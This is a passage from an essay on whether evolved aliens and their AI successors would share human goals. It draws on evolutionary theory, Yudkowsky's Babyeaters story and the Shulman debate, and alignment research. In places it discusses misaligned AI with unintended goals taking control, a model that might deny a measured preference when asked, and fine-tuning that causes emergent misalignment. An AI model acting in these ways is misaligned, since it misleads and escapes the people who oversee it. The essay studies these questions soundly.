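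Bostrom offers the list in passing and does not claim that every alien has all these motives. Some items have firmer support than others. An animal that ignored hunger and injury would leave few descendants on any planet. Loyalty and resentment depend much more on how a species lives, and Bostrom does not specify who belongs to the group or what counts as free-riding.

### What selection needs and what it leaves open

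Natural selection happens wherever things copy themselves with small inherited differences, some of which help them leave more copies. Improvement requires some copying errors, but too many would soon cause deterioration. Charles Darwin worked out natural selection without knowing about genes, and the process does not depend on DNA, carbon or an Earth-like planet. It is also the only known way for parts that look designed, such as eyes and limbs, to arise without a designer. Anything complicated enough to build a radio telescope must therefore have evolved or been designed by something that evolved.

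Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, but animals do not usually want descendants as such. They want food, warmth and sex, which led to descendants in the environments where their ancestors lived. Two species under the same evolutionary pressure can therefore come to want different things, if those wants were about equally effective at producing descendants.

Details such as mating habits can decide whether the members of a species devote themselves to the colony or to their own young. A termite worker would pass half her genes to each child of her own, and a full sibling also carries half her genes on average. She therefore spreads her genes equally well by having one child or by helping her mother raise one more sibling, and if helping is easier, selection favours helping. But if the queen mates with many males, most of the worker's siblings are half-siblings,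 who share only a quarter of her genes. Selection then favours helping only if she adds more than two half-siblings for every child she gives up.

The major increases in complexity on Earth came when separate replicators joined into one larger unit, as when single cells formed bodies and insects formed colonies. Each time, something had to stop the parts from working against one another. A human body starts as a single cell, so its cells are clones and a liver cell gains nothing by competing with the rest. Theory predicts that complex aliens will also consist of units within units, with something at each level that aligns the units' interests. Evolution on another planet might even have gone further than on Earth and produced a society of societies, in which whole colonies specialise and none can survive alone.

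These predictions concern the structure of organisms, and they leave room for very different motives. Individuals in a society of societies might be as devoted to it as liver cells are to a body, while members of a looser species might care mostly about their own families. Cooperation also need not be complete. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that conflict was important when insect colonies first evolved, for example over replacing the founding queen, and remained so afterwards. If he is right, resentment of cheats may be one of the more widespread social motives, since even close relatives can gain by cheating each other.

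### The case for convergence

The Cambridge zoologist Arik Kershenbaum uses flight to illustrate convergent evolution in a Quanta Magazine interview, *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien* (2021). Flight evolved four times on Earth, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and each time with wings. An animal can cross a fluid by jumping, floating or generating lift, and it needs a wing to generate lift. Bees use their wings differently from bats, because an insect is so small that it must produce lift on the backward stroke as well as the forward one, but both have a membrane on stiff supports. The laws of physics, which are the same on every planet, leave few alternatives.

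Kershenbaum extends this reasoning to social life, arguing that animals on any planet may cooperate if both sides benefit. Building a radio telescope requires many individuals to exchange a great many ideas, and he argues that any communication system flexible enough for this would count as language. He also expects the ancestors of such a species to have sung, danced and told stories long before they had science, because these activities hold groups together and spread useful information. He considers aliens with rockets but no art possible but unlikely, although the psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that music has no survival value of its own. The University of Cambridge quotes Kershenbaum as saying that we could justifiably call aliens human if they had intelligence, language, culture and a society like ours.

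He makes an important exception for family feeling. Much of the cooperation on Earth is between relatives, who share genes, and nobody knows what aliens have instead of genes. If relatedness works differently on their planet, he says, their social life may be completely different too. Aliens might then lack devotion to children and loyalty to kin, which are both central to human morality, or have them in forms we would not recognise.

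The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris is more confident, and in *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence* (2022) he considers the evolution of something like a human inevitable. In a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, he argued that if evolution is predictable on Earth, its results should apply everywhere, as in any other science. In *Predicting extraterrestrials* (2011), he said that science fiction is almost certainly wrong to make aliens unfamiliar but may well be right to make them dangerous.

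If humanlike beings are inevitable on Earth-like planets, they should be common, but nobody has found any. Conway Morris admits the difficulty. "We should not be alone, but we are," he told the University of Cambridge. In another talk, which Smithsonian Magazine describes, he argued that crows, chimpanzees and other animals will never match human powers of abstraction and introspection. This is consistent with his main claim if only one lineage on each planet develops those powers. But convergence is so persuasive for wings because flight evolved four times on Earth. That kind of evidence is missing for a mind able to build a civilization, which evolved once.

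Minsky (1985), one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that aliens would converge on similar ways of thinking. He reasoned that every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, so it needs the concept of a thing to keep track of materials and the concept of a goal to decide how to use its time. He also believed that some ideas are so much simpler than any alternative that almost every evolving intelligence will come across them.

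Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand of the simplest possible computing machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by making a string of symbols longer one symbol at a time. Arithmetic also resists small changes. If we try to invent a number system without 4, we have to decide what 2 plus 2 makes, and repairing the consequences gives us the ordinary numbers again under new names.

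Minsky called his own arguments "very weak" and allowed that they might apply only to early stages of mental evolution, when beings are still concerned with survival and control over their surroundings. Even if the arguments succeed, they show only that aliens will have goals, without showing which ones. A machine whose only goal is making paperclips would need arithmetic as much as we do. To argue from shared concepts to shared goals, we would need a motive as simple as counting and as hard to alter. Minsky's closest candidate is self-awareness, which he thinks problem-solvers need to look after their own welfare.

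A bolder claim, common in online debates, is that any alien that thinks, talks and lives in groups would very probably be deeply similar to us. On this view, a species that lacked one of these traits would never reach human-level intelligence, or else we would not call it intelligent. Sceptics reply by imagining a change in some detail of biology. If intelligence had arisen in elephants, which face few threats, they might be less prone than humans to see patterns that are not there. An egg-laying species would lack the long pregnancies that almost every human society surrounds with rituals and taboos. Defenders answer that it would have egg rituals instead. But if "deeply similar" can cover every such change, the claim implies little about what aliens would want.

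The forum essay *Alien Axiology* applies convergence to values. It predicts that species will become more social and cooperative as they grow more intelligent and spread into more environments, and cites games between humans and dolphins as an example of cooperation across species. This trend is doubtful even on Earth, where octopuses are intelligent but mostly solitary, and ants cooperate more closely than most intelligent mammals. The essay also excludes the most obvious counterexample, the extinctions that humans have caused, on the grounds that they were mostly unintentional.

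### Accidents of ancestry

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life and expected it to turn out differently, probably without *Homo sapiens*. Kershenbaum says in Quanta Magazine that each replay would differ, except where physics and the rules of evolution constrain the outcome. We have four limbs only because a fish with four fins crawled out of the sea almost 400 million years ago, and we could easily have had six or eight. Perhaps social motives are similar. Every cooperative species needs some way to discourage cheating, but the emotions that do so may be as accidental as our number of limbs.

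In *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology*, the anthropologist Barkow agrees with Kershenbaum that a species with advanced technology must be social. It must also have culture, because a solitary species, however clever, would be very unlikely to accumulate enough knowledge. But he thinks species with very different evolutionary histories could meet these conditions.

Our ancestors probably killed one another in rival bands, which favoured groups whose members cooperated well and learned quickly. Barkow thinks this may also be why people divide so readily into hostile groups, though he admits the inference is somewhat circular. If an alien species' main enemy was instead a second intelligent species, the aliens might develop an automatic hostility to all other intelligent beings and regard peace with them as insanity. If they searched the sky for signals, they might be doing so to find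 enemies.

Barkow also imagines an ancient society that has let only conformists breed for a very long time. Its members would learn the rules almost automatically and find breaking them unthinkable, so the society would need no police and little government. In another of his species, the young hatch on their own, as frogs do, and learn from adults only later in their development. Nobody knows whose children are whose, so parents cannot pass on wealth or rank, and a hereditary aristocracy could never form.

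The species without parents lacks at least one motive on Bostrom's list, the wish to protect one's offspring, and the conformists would rarely have reason to resent free-riders. Barkow does not estimate how often any of these histories would occur. But in his examples, fairly modest changes in enemies, breeding and development lead to large changes in motive, even though the species keep the social life and culture that the case for convergence requires.

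Social animals on Earth also differ a great deal. Chimpanzee males band together to kill members of neighbouring groups. Nobody has seen bonobos do this, although the two lineages separated only one or two million years ago. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin speculated that if people lived under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. None of these animals has founded a civilization, so the strangest ways of life may be incompatible with technology. For example, a species may need to cooperate with strangers to develop technology, which would rule out most ants. The need for technology less obviously rules out the temperament of chimpanzees or bonobos. Evolution may thus confine founding species to a small region of possible minds that still contains many different ones, as in the earlier model with 80 of 100 features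 fixed.

### Babyeaters and Super Happy People

Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) is a thought experiment about how bad such differences could be. In its first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human starship meets crystalline, insect-like aliens whom the crew call Babyeaters. Their ancestors spawned hundreds of young at a time and took up farming when about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Each tribe kept its young in one pen but could not grow enough food for all. A tribe raised more healthy adults if it killed most of the young early, but each parent did better by sparing its own, so the tribes treated merciful parents as traitors. The emotions that evolved to enforce the killing later became the basis of honour, friendship and concern for the tribe, and the Babyeaters' word for "good" means eating children.

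Parents love the children who are killed. The victims are old enough to talk, and they protest as they die. The killing is no longer necessary, because the Babyeaters could alter themselves to have only one child each, but they choose not to. Eating children has become a final goal for them. As a reader pointed out in the comments, the benefit to the group explains how they came to value it but plays no part in their moral reasoning.

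The Babyeaters have every social motive on Bostrom's list. They are loyal to their group, care about their standing in it and hate free-riders, but to them a free-rider is a parent who spares a child. They also have science, literature and world peace. They have no concept of forgiveness, and they used to fight every war until one side was extinct. Then some of them came to believe that a large group could make a reasonable mistake for lack of information and need not die for it. The believers in science killed all the unbelievers, and the wars ended.

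The Super Happy People, who appear later in the novella, want to remove all pain, a goal even closer to an ordinary animal motive. They have already done so for themselves, and they are as appalled by humans, who let their children suffer, as the humans are by the Babyeaters. They intend to stop humans from suffering too, by changing them. Most people would like less pain, but the crew see this as a threat because it would also take away much of what they think makes them human.

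The three species are far more like one another than any of them is like a paperclip machine, yet each has high regret if another decides how everyone should live. This supports the view that goals in a small region can conflict severely. But a novelist can invent any alien, so it matters whether anything like the Babyeaters could evolve.

### Shulman's objection

In the comments on the first chapter, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that the Babyeaters' impartial slaughter of their young would be very unlikely to evolve. If some parents hide their own children from the killing, Babyeaters must be able to recognise their own young. Many animals on Earth feed their own offspring in preference to others, and many let the weakest starve. Parents who did the same would evolve much more easily than the elaborate instincts needed to enforce an impartial slaughter. Selective provisioning, as Shulman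 called it, would therefore probably have appeared in some groups first and then spread to the rest.

The common pen also creates a problem that killing children does not solve. Suppose a tribe has a hundred parents, who each divide their effort equally between spawning young and growing food. The amount of food determines how many young survive, and every child in the pen has the same chance of surviving. If one parent stops farming and spawns full-time, the food supply falls by 1 per cent but that parent's share of the young almost doubles, so it has nearly twice as many surviving children. Every other parent has the same incentive to farm less, and the incentive disappears only when each parent spends about 1 per cent of its effort on food and the tribe is close to starvation.

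Shulman concluded that the surviving tribes would be those that punished parents for contributing too little food. With more food and fewer offspring, these tribes would have little need to kill their young.

Yudkowsky replied that evolution often fails to make improvements that look simple. He had also given the Babyeaters unusual traits that strengthen selection between groups, which is normally weak because individuals who exploit their group have more offspring than those who serve it. The Babyeaters remember reputations, and they punish both cheats and anyone who fails to punish cheats. Their tribes also fight wars of extermination, and because they do not have two sexes, a defeated tribe disappears completely instead of losing only its men. Yudkowsky compared them to ants, which are closely but not perfectly related and prevent one another from breeding.

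Shulman accepted that baby-eating might be stable once every tribe practised it. He said the story involved no contradiction, but did involve "a probabilistic surprise". Reaching that state would take far stronger social control than any human society has had, and a tribe that let parents feed their own young would have an advantage before the practice became universal.

Shulman gave the example of a tribe that puts 90 per cent of its effort into spawning and 10 per cent into food. It produces 5,000 young but can feed only 30. If output is proportional to effort, a tribe that put about 95 per cent of its effort into food would have about 285 young and enough food for all of them. It would raise more than nine times as many adults without killing any children. He argued that a gene for enforcing larger contributions of food would spread through the same selection between groups that Yudkowsky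 relied on.

Yudkowsky answered that producing infants takes far fewer resources than raising growing children. If spawning the surplus young took only 10 per cent of a tribe's effort, ending the practice would increase its food by at most a ninth. The first individuals to demand the change would also be condemning everyone else, who would cast them out. He added that the killing might help the tribe by removing children with poor immune systems.

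The dispute therefore depends largely on how much of its parents' resources a child uses before the age at which it dies. Shulman's argument seems stronger, because children who can talk and run from their parents have probably used more than a negligible amount. Yudkowsky mentioned a laboratory experiment in which selection between groups had produced cannibalism, but he admitted that he had wanted baby-eating aliens before he found the biology. He thought he could get away with this in fiction but said he would have to rethink it from scratch for real life.

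Shulman still guessed that a large share of evolved civilizations followed evolutionary paths at least as abhorrent as the Babyeaters'. It looked to him like the great majority, though he said it was very hard to be confident. He complained that Yudkowsky could have chosen an example that was both more probable and more abhorrent, and Yudkowsky asked him to name one.

Shulman gave no calculation, but a simple one shows how he could be right even if evolution favours familiar motives. Suppose we would find a species abhorrent unless it shared ten separate moral commitments with us, and each has an 80 per cent chance of evolving. If the ten are independent, only about 11 per cent of species will have them all. They are probably not independent, though. A species that cares about the suffering of its young may also be more likely to care about other suffering, which would make the proportion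 higher.

The participants disagreed about how bad the Babyeaters were. Shulman preferred a world of Babyeaters to one of paperclips, while Yudkowsky preferred the paperclips, as long as the machine making them was not simulating conscious beings. Richard Hollerith, another commenter, thought it worse to fill the universe with black holes than with suffering.

### How typical is humanity?

The Babyeaters write science fiction too, and nearly all the aliens in it eat their children. In some of the stories, wise elder aliens explain that no species could develop intelligence and cooperation without eating its children. The Babyeaters are generalising from a single case, and human theorists also have only one civilization to study.

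Finding a motive in our own civilization is only weak evidence that most others have it. Suppose we have no idea what share of civilizations has the motive, so we treat every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If our civilization is a random draw and has the motive, the expected share rises from a half to two thirds, and there is still a one in four chance that most civilizations lack it. The evidence is even weaker if we chose the motive because we had noticed it in ourselves.

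*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* uses the assumption that we are typical differently. The paper concludes that we may be the only intelligent civilization in the observable universe, provided that intelligence elsewhere requires evolutionary transitions similar to those on Earth. If there were a much easier route to intelligence, most civilizations would have taken it, and if we are typical, we probably would have too. This gives us some reason to think that other founding species had a history broadly similar to ours. But humans share most of their evolutionary history with chimpanzees and a good deal of it with ants, so a similar history does not guarantee similar motives.

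Recent comparisons of humanity with other space-faring civilizations give more weight to those that would control more resources. They also focus on the few individuals who would have the most influence on a civilization's first superintelligences, who on Earth might number between ten and ten thousand. These individuals emerge from many stages of competition. Life based on carbon and water may appear sooner and more often than other kinds, and some planets are better suited to it. On each planet, the first species to develop technology takes over, and within that species the richest regions, states and companies outcompete the rest. Wars and environmental collapse eliminate some of the civilizations that cooperate badly. The survivors might tend to have leaders who are ambitious, technically able and good at working in large groups.

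This reasoning assumes that early civilizations exclude later ones, or at least limit what they can do. It also assumes that each race has very few winners and that similar traits win on every planet. Nobody has measured how strong these effects are, and estimates of how often life leads to a space-faring civilization span at least 40 orders of magnitude. The traits that win these races are mostly abilities rather than final goals. The Babyeaters, for example, are peaceful, scientific and very good at cooperating, so they would probably do well in most of these races.

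The comparison then relies on a principle of mediocrity: if we have no information that distinguishes humanity from other civilizations, we should expect it to produce about as much value as they do. This could be true even if civilizations differed enormously. Suppose half of them produce 100 units of value and half produce none, and we do not know which half includes us. The expected value is 50 for us and 50 for any other civilization, but if we choose two civilizations at random, half the time one will produce 100 units and the other none. The principle may help someone decide how much would be lost if humanity died out and aliens used its share of the galaxy, but it gives no reason to expect that those aliens would want what we want.

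If we measure value by human standards, we have at least one reason to think humanity is better than average, because human evolution partly shaped those standards. A Babyeater using Babyeater standards would have just as much reason to think the same of its own species.

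## How goals pass from a species to its machine successors

A Babyeater civilization would carry baby-eating to other stars only if its machine successors still wanted it. Natural selection does not build those successors, so they need not share the motives it gave their founders. This handover may therefore make civilizations' goals diverge more than any other step does, though under some assumptions it leaves the divergence unchanged or even reduces it.

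Members of a species may enhance their own brains or upload them. They may also build machines, which AI researchers call aligned if they share their builders' goals and misaligned or unaligned if they have other goals, usually by accident.

### Enhanced and uploaded minds

An upload starts with every motive of the original brain. If uploads ruled every civilization, their goals would at first be about as similar as those of the individuals they were copied from. But if only a few members of each species became uploads, their personal quirks would become differences between civilizations.

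Some people expect uploads to keep their evolved motives for a very long time, because many of those motives are already ancient. Nearly all animals try to stay alive, and social animals seek company. *Maiasaura*, a dinosaur that lived about 76 million years ago, seems to have had relationships we would recognise. If such motives have lasted that long, another million years might not change them much.

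Sceptics reply that these motives lasted because animals kept needing them to reproduce. An upload can copy itself without sex, parental care or food, so in this respect it differs more from a living person than a person does from a dinosaur. An upload might also experience a million years in only a thousand calendar years, if it ran a thousand times faster than a brain.

Some apparent changes in values are only changes in means. A cave-dweller might pity people who never hunt or sit round a campfire, until he learned that they had better shelter, more food and plenty of company. A society without contraception or modern medicine may treat casual sex as a serious danger, while a society with both does not, although people in both want to stay healthy. If most changes after uploading were of this sort, two species' uploads could adopt very strange habits yet keep their old final goals. But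 uploads could also edit their own brains, which could remove a final goal without any selection.

### Machines that share their makers' goals

Perfect alignment would preserve the differences between species. An aligned machine built by Babyeaters would help them eat children, and one built by the Super Happy People would help them abolish pain. In the toy model, where two evolved species differ on 10 of 100 features on average, their aligned machines would differ on the same 10. Solving the alignment problem therefore gives no reason to expect civilizations to agree, and it would give them far more power to act on their disagreements.

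It is also unclear what it means for a machine to share a species' goals when the species' members disagree. Yudkowsky's best-known answer is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It starts from all living humans and weights them equally. Critics ask why anyone who controlled the machine would accept equal weights. Defenders reply that the choice of weights may matter less than it seems, because one generous person's extrapolated wishes would probably include satisfying everyone else's.

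That reply depends on generosity surviving the extrapolation, and it may not work for other species. Among the Babyeaters, for example, nearly every adult approves of eating children, and the children who object have no vote. The result would also depend on the rules for extrapolating, so two civilizations with the same founding motives could build aligned machines with different goals.

### Machines that do not

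Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it performs well on the tasks they set, rather than by writing its goals line by line. This selects for good performance, which many different goals could produce during training.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training is likely to give a machine strange preferences that nobody intended. They compare training with evolution. Our ancestors did better if they ate sugar, which supplied energy, so they evolved a taste for sweetness, and people now buy sweeteners with almost no energy. An observer who knew only that evolution favors reproduction would not have predicted this. If the comparison is right, a machine's preferences could look harmless until it became powerful enough to satisfy them in ways that were impossible during training.

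Evolution also produces wants that only loosely match what it selects for, so this argument alone does not show that machines would be stranger than aliens. That claim depends on differences between evolution and training. Evolution always favours whatever persists and multiplies, whereas developers reward whatever makes a system good at the tasks they have chosen. A genome is also far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so it can provide only rough instructions and the rest must be learned, while training adjusts a machine's connections directly.

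A species' social history may also shape its goals. Our ancestors needed allies outside their families, could not calculate exactly what they would gain from each act of kindness, and changed too fast for selection to remove the excess kindness. These conditions may explain why humans can care about strangers. Some aliens may have had a similar history, but a machine that can calculate the benefits of cooperation precisely would not need a general fondness for others.

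On this view, human goals are closer to those of alien species than to those of the misaligned machines humans might build. This is because the same pressure to reproduce shaped what every evolved species wants, although each species may have inherited different parts of the goal of reproducing.

The post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* objects that people often rely on a stereotype, either picturing a paperclip maximizer or assuming that any AI will have alien or random preferences unless its makers take extraordinary care. The evidence that people think this way comes partly from a Twitter poll, which is thin support, and explaining why people hold a belief cannot show that the belief is wrong. But the objection does identify a gap in the argument, because a machine that learns from its makers' writing has a source of human values that a paperclip maximizer lacks.

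### Rough odds for aliens and for misaligned AI

In 2022 an AI-alignment researcher published guesses about how good the future would be under different rulers. He considered humans helped by superintelligence, humans without it, aliens who had solved their own alignment problem, and a misaligned AI built on Earth. He sorted the outcomes into seven categories:

- Strong Utopia: the future achieves at least 95 per cent of its potential value.
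- Weak Utopia: it falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious civilizations of ordinary humans.
- Pretty Good: it is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
- Conscious Meh: it contains a lot of conscious experience and is no worse than an empty universe, but it is not Pretty Good.
- Unconscious Meh: it is equally mediocre and contains little or no consciousness.
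- Weak Dystopia: it is worse than an empty universe.
- Strong Dystopia: it is about as bad as physics allows.

He called his numbers very rough and unstable, and expected to find some of them inconsistent if he thought about them for longer. If humans never built superintelligence and nobody else interfered, he gave odds of 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 for the first six categories and practically nothing for Strong Dystopia. The odds add up to 73, so they give a Weak Utopia a chance of 50/73, or about 68 per cent.

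He thought outsiders were much more likely to take over if humans had no superintelligence. In that case, he gave evolved aliens a 50 per cent chance of ending up in control, a misaligned AI built by aliens 30 per cent and humans only 20 per cent. The combined odds were about 1 : 5 : 7 : 5 : 14 : 1.

We can work out roughly what these figures imply about the aliens. Subtracting the 20 per cent of futures under human control leaves 80 per cent. If we assume that misaligned AI always leads to Unconscious Meh, which is close to what the researcher expects, that accounts for another 30 per cent. The rest describes the aliens.

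| Outcome | Humans alone, without superintelligence | The same humans, with possible takeovers | Aliens who solved alignment (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 14% | 3% | 1% |
| Weak Utopia | 68% | 15% | 3% |
| Pretty Good | 3% | 21% | 41% |
| Conscious Meh | 7% | 15% | 28% |
| Unconscious Meh | 7% | 42% | 22% |
| Weak Dystopia | 1% | 3% | 6% |

The figures in the last column could easily be off by several points, because he rounded the combined odds to whole numbers. Even so, by his figures, the aliens have about a 45 per cent chance of a future that is at least Pretty Good, while misaligned AI has almost none. If his guesses are right, random aliens are much closer to us by human standards than misaligned machines are.

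But they do not put aliens close to us in terms of regret. The researcher expected a large drop in value from humans with superintelligence to humans without it, another from there to aliens, and another to misaligned AI. Even if each of the first two drops were only a factor of ten, the aliens would produce 1 per cent of the value that humans with superintelligence could have. That would still be far more than the misaligned AI would produce, but if we count an empty universe as zero, our regret is 99 per cent under the aliens and nearly 100 per cent under the AI.

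Greater similarity also makes very bad outcomes more likely. A being that cares about conscious experience may create a great deal of joy or suffering, while a paperclip maximizer has no particular reason to produce either. The Babyeaters horrify humans because both species care about children. In the table, the aliens have a higher chance of Weak Dystopia than the humans do, and a much higher chance of a good future than the misaligned AI does.

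The odds also depend heavily on guesses about consciousness. The researcher gave about a 25 to 33 per cent chance that many advanced alien species are conscious, and a 25 per cent chance that his understanding of consciousness contained huge mistakes. He was 90 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of randomly produced superintelligent AIs would be conscious. He did not explain the theory of consciousness behind these figures, so they are hard to check.

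Some readers were confused about whose values to use. One complained that the exercise combined two questions, how the future would go and what is valuable. The reply was that readers should judge each outcome by their own values. This is a reasonable way to make a personal forecast, but it limits what we can learn from the odds about how far apart goals are. Two people could predict the same alien behavior and still give different odds, because only one of them thought a galaxy of unconscious but fascinating creatures was worth having.

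### Could an unaligned machine be a good successor?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, took a less gloomy view of some unaligned machines. *analyzing the moral value of unaligned ais* quotes his remark that many people have a strong intuition that we should be happy for our AI descendants. He thought this intuition came from comparing machines with children, and that comparing them with companies would be just as accurate. An automated soft-drink company might spread through the universe maximizing some distorted version of profit, and it isn't obvious that this would be worth anything.

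He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9, so giving it control would lose less than 10 per cent of the value of an aligned AI.

Christiano tentatively guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to build an aligned one. On that estimate, about 75 per cent would still be lost, so a typical unaligned AI would be far from a good successor. But he said that more thought might move his estimate down to zero or up to more than 90 per cent.

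Christiano's best candidate for a good successor was an evolved species. People would simulate an Earth-like world until an intelligent species appeared, then show that species the real world and hand over control. These beings would be unaligned with us, since nobody had tried to give them our goals, but their motives would come from the same sort of process as ours. Christiano doubted that small inaccuracies in the simulation, such as planets 10 per cent smaller than real ones, would matter much morally.

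He imagined many civilizations doing this instead of risking extinction, with each giving its world to another. Selfish civilizations could exploit the arrangement by accepting control of other worlds and never giving up their own, so a civilization would first have to test its simulated species for generosity. Others in the discussion doubted that anyone could test this reliably, because it would mean predicting how an unfamiliar society would behave in situations that would take too much computing power to simulate.

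This route would give each civilization the goals of a randomly chosen evolved species that had passed the test. No civilization would have kept its own founders' goals, but goals would still vary between civilizations about as much as they do among founding species that can pass the test. Whether civilizations inherit their founders' goals is therefore a separate question from how similar their goals are to one another.

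The researcher who gave the 2022 odds was sceptical of cruder versions of this idea, such as training AIs in a pen and rewarding them for multiplying. He expected such machines to be hardly better than other misaligned ones, because their architecture would still be very different from a brain and the pen would differ importantly from natural evolution. He and Christiano disagree partly because Christiano imagined a very faithful copy of evolution, while he imagined a crude one. Nobody knows how faithful the copy would need to be.

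One critic objected that if a simulated species is a good successor because it values what we value, then it is aligned, whether or not anyone intended that. But Christiano used "alignment" to mean that a machine tries to do what its operators want. A kind alien who had never heard of us would not be aligned in that sense, even if it made the galaxy a very good place.

Another participant thought that even a universe of paperclips would not be so bad, because it would leave a permanent mark of human civilization. The participant also expected the values of our biological descendants to seem about as ridiculous to us as making paperclips. Most people would find this hard to accept, but the loss from an unaligned successor does depend on what the founders care about as well as on the machine's goals.

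### Do trained systems come to want the same things?

Large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, provide some evidence about how training shapes preferences. If different models end up with similar preferences, something in their training must cause the similarity.

The newest evidence, by contrast, shows almost no correlation between the preferences of models of different sizes. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compares the travel preferences generated by models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The number of destinations did not change steadily with size either, at 100 for the smallest model, 32 for the middle one and 54 for the largest. Tastes in travel, however, are weak evidence of whether models would share deeper values.

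*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for convergence. The researchers had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They also asked each question with the order reversed, to cancel any bias towards the first option.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. This gives every outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², because a language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. The probability of choosing x over y is

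P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76 per cent of the time. If the fitted values predict the choices well, the choices behave as though they came from a consistent ranking.

The fit improved as models grew larger. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle, such as preferring a parrot to a car, a car to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot, fell below 1 per cent. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time.

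Mazeika and colleagues compared models by measuring the cosine similarity of their lists of values, which is 1 if two lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. More capable models, as judged by their scores on a broad knowledge test, had values more similar to each other's, even across model families. The researchers suspect this is because the models learn from much of the same text.

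The values that models converged on were not always ones people would want. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference if asked directly. They also showed that developers can change a model's values after the initial training. Retraining a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly reduced its political bias, and the effect carried over to new situations.

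*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which the moral judgments of larger models varied less from the general trend. The paper suggests that larger models may be approaching a common moral profile that reflects the mixture of people in their training data, or that each may be growing more consistent without coming to share one set of values. Only the first explanation would mean that the models' values are converging.

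Critics have also questioned whether these models have stable values at all. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences among countries shift with its deployment context. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared models' answers of different lengths and found inconsistencies in the values they expressed. If a model's ranking depends so much on the setting, two models may appear highly similar partly because both were asked the same kind of question.

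A model may also express a preference without acting on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes they had said they strongly preferred in return for better work. On every task, every model did no better than when it was offered an outcome it disliked or nothing at all. This does not directly contradict *Utility Engineering*, where the largest models named their highest-valued option in more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions, because answering a question such as which painting to save from a fire only requires a model to state a preference, not to work harder for it.

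Further training can make similar models diverge again. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code have given malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. So two machines that learned from the same text might end up with very different values because of a small difference late in their training.

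The evidence for convergence is therefore suggestive but limited, and it concerns ordinary choices. As the eleventh-good example showed, a slight difference in values can lead to total regret. Two language models could give nearly identical answers about 500 familiar outcomes and still choose very different futures if they had the power to rearrange a galaxy.

### One species' text

All these models learned from the writing of a single species. Any conclusion drawn from them about machines on other worlds is an inference that depends on why the models agree with one another.

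If large models agree because their training text overlaps, as Mazeika and colleagues suspect, alien machines would probably resemble their own makers. A model trained on Babyeater literature would learn that good people eat children. Agreement among models trained on human text would then be evidence of inheritance within a civilization and give no reason to expect agreement between civilizations. But if large models agree because of the learning process itself, or because any capable learner discovers the same moral truths, machines on different worlds might agree too. Experiments on human text cannot easily separate these explanations. Training models on text from cultures that had little contact would help, although all the writers would still be human.

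Machines trained on text might also inherit a species' public ideals more fully than its appetites. A model can learn from novels that hungry people look for food without ever being hungry itself, and people praise honesty and kindness in writing more consistently than they practice them. For humans this could be an improvement, but the Babyeaters' public ideals include eating children. A civilization could instead train its machines mostly by rewarding success at tasks, in which case its founders' values would have less influence on the machines' goals.

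In the toy model, the average difference between civilizations depends heavily on whether misaligned machines have similar goals. The researcher who gave the 2022 odds guessed that about a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If these failures are independent, there is a 4/9 chance that both civilizations in a random pair have aligned rulers, and a 5/9 chance that at least one has a misaligned ruler. Suppose that aligned rulers differ on 10 of 100 features on average, as their founders did, and that a misaligned ruler differs from an aligned one on 50. The table gives the average difference between two civilizations, first if misaligned machines have random goals and then if they all have the same goal.

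| Share of civilizations with misaligned rulers | Misaligned goals are random | All misaligned machines share one goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| One third | 32 | 27 |
| Nine tenths | 50 | 9 |

If a third of civilizations fail to align their machines, the average difference between civilizations' goals is much larger than it was among the founding species, whether or not the misaligned machines share a goal, because so many pairs combine an aligned ruler with a misaligned one. If nine tenths fail and all their machines have the same goal, the average difference is slightly smaller than it was among the founding species, even though most civilizations' goals have moved far from their founders'.

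Misaligned machines are unlikely to all have exactly the same goal. The 2022 researcher expected them to produce simpler and more uniform futures than evolved aliens would, but futures that are each uniform can still differ from one another. One machine's goal might be to fill its galaxy with a particular molecule, while its neighbour's might be to do the same with a different molecule. Both galaxies would look equally dull to us, but each would be worthless by the standards of the other machine's goal.

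## Whether goals survive self-modification and reflection

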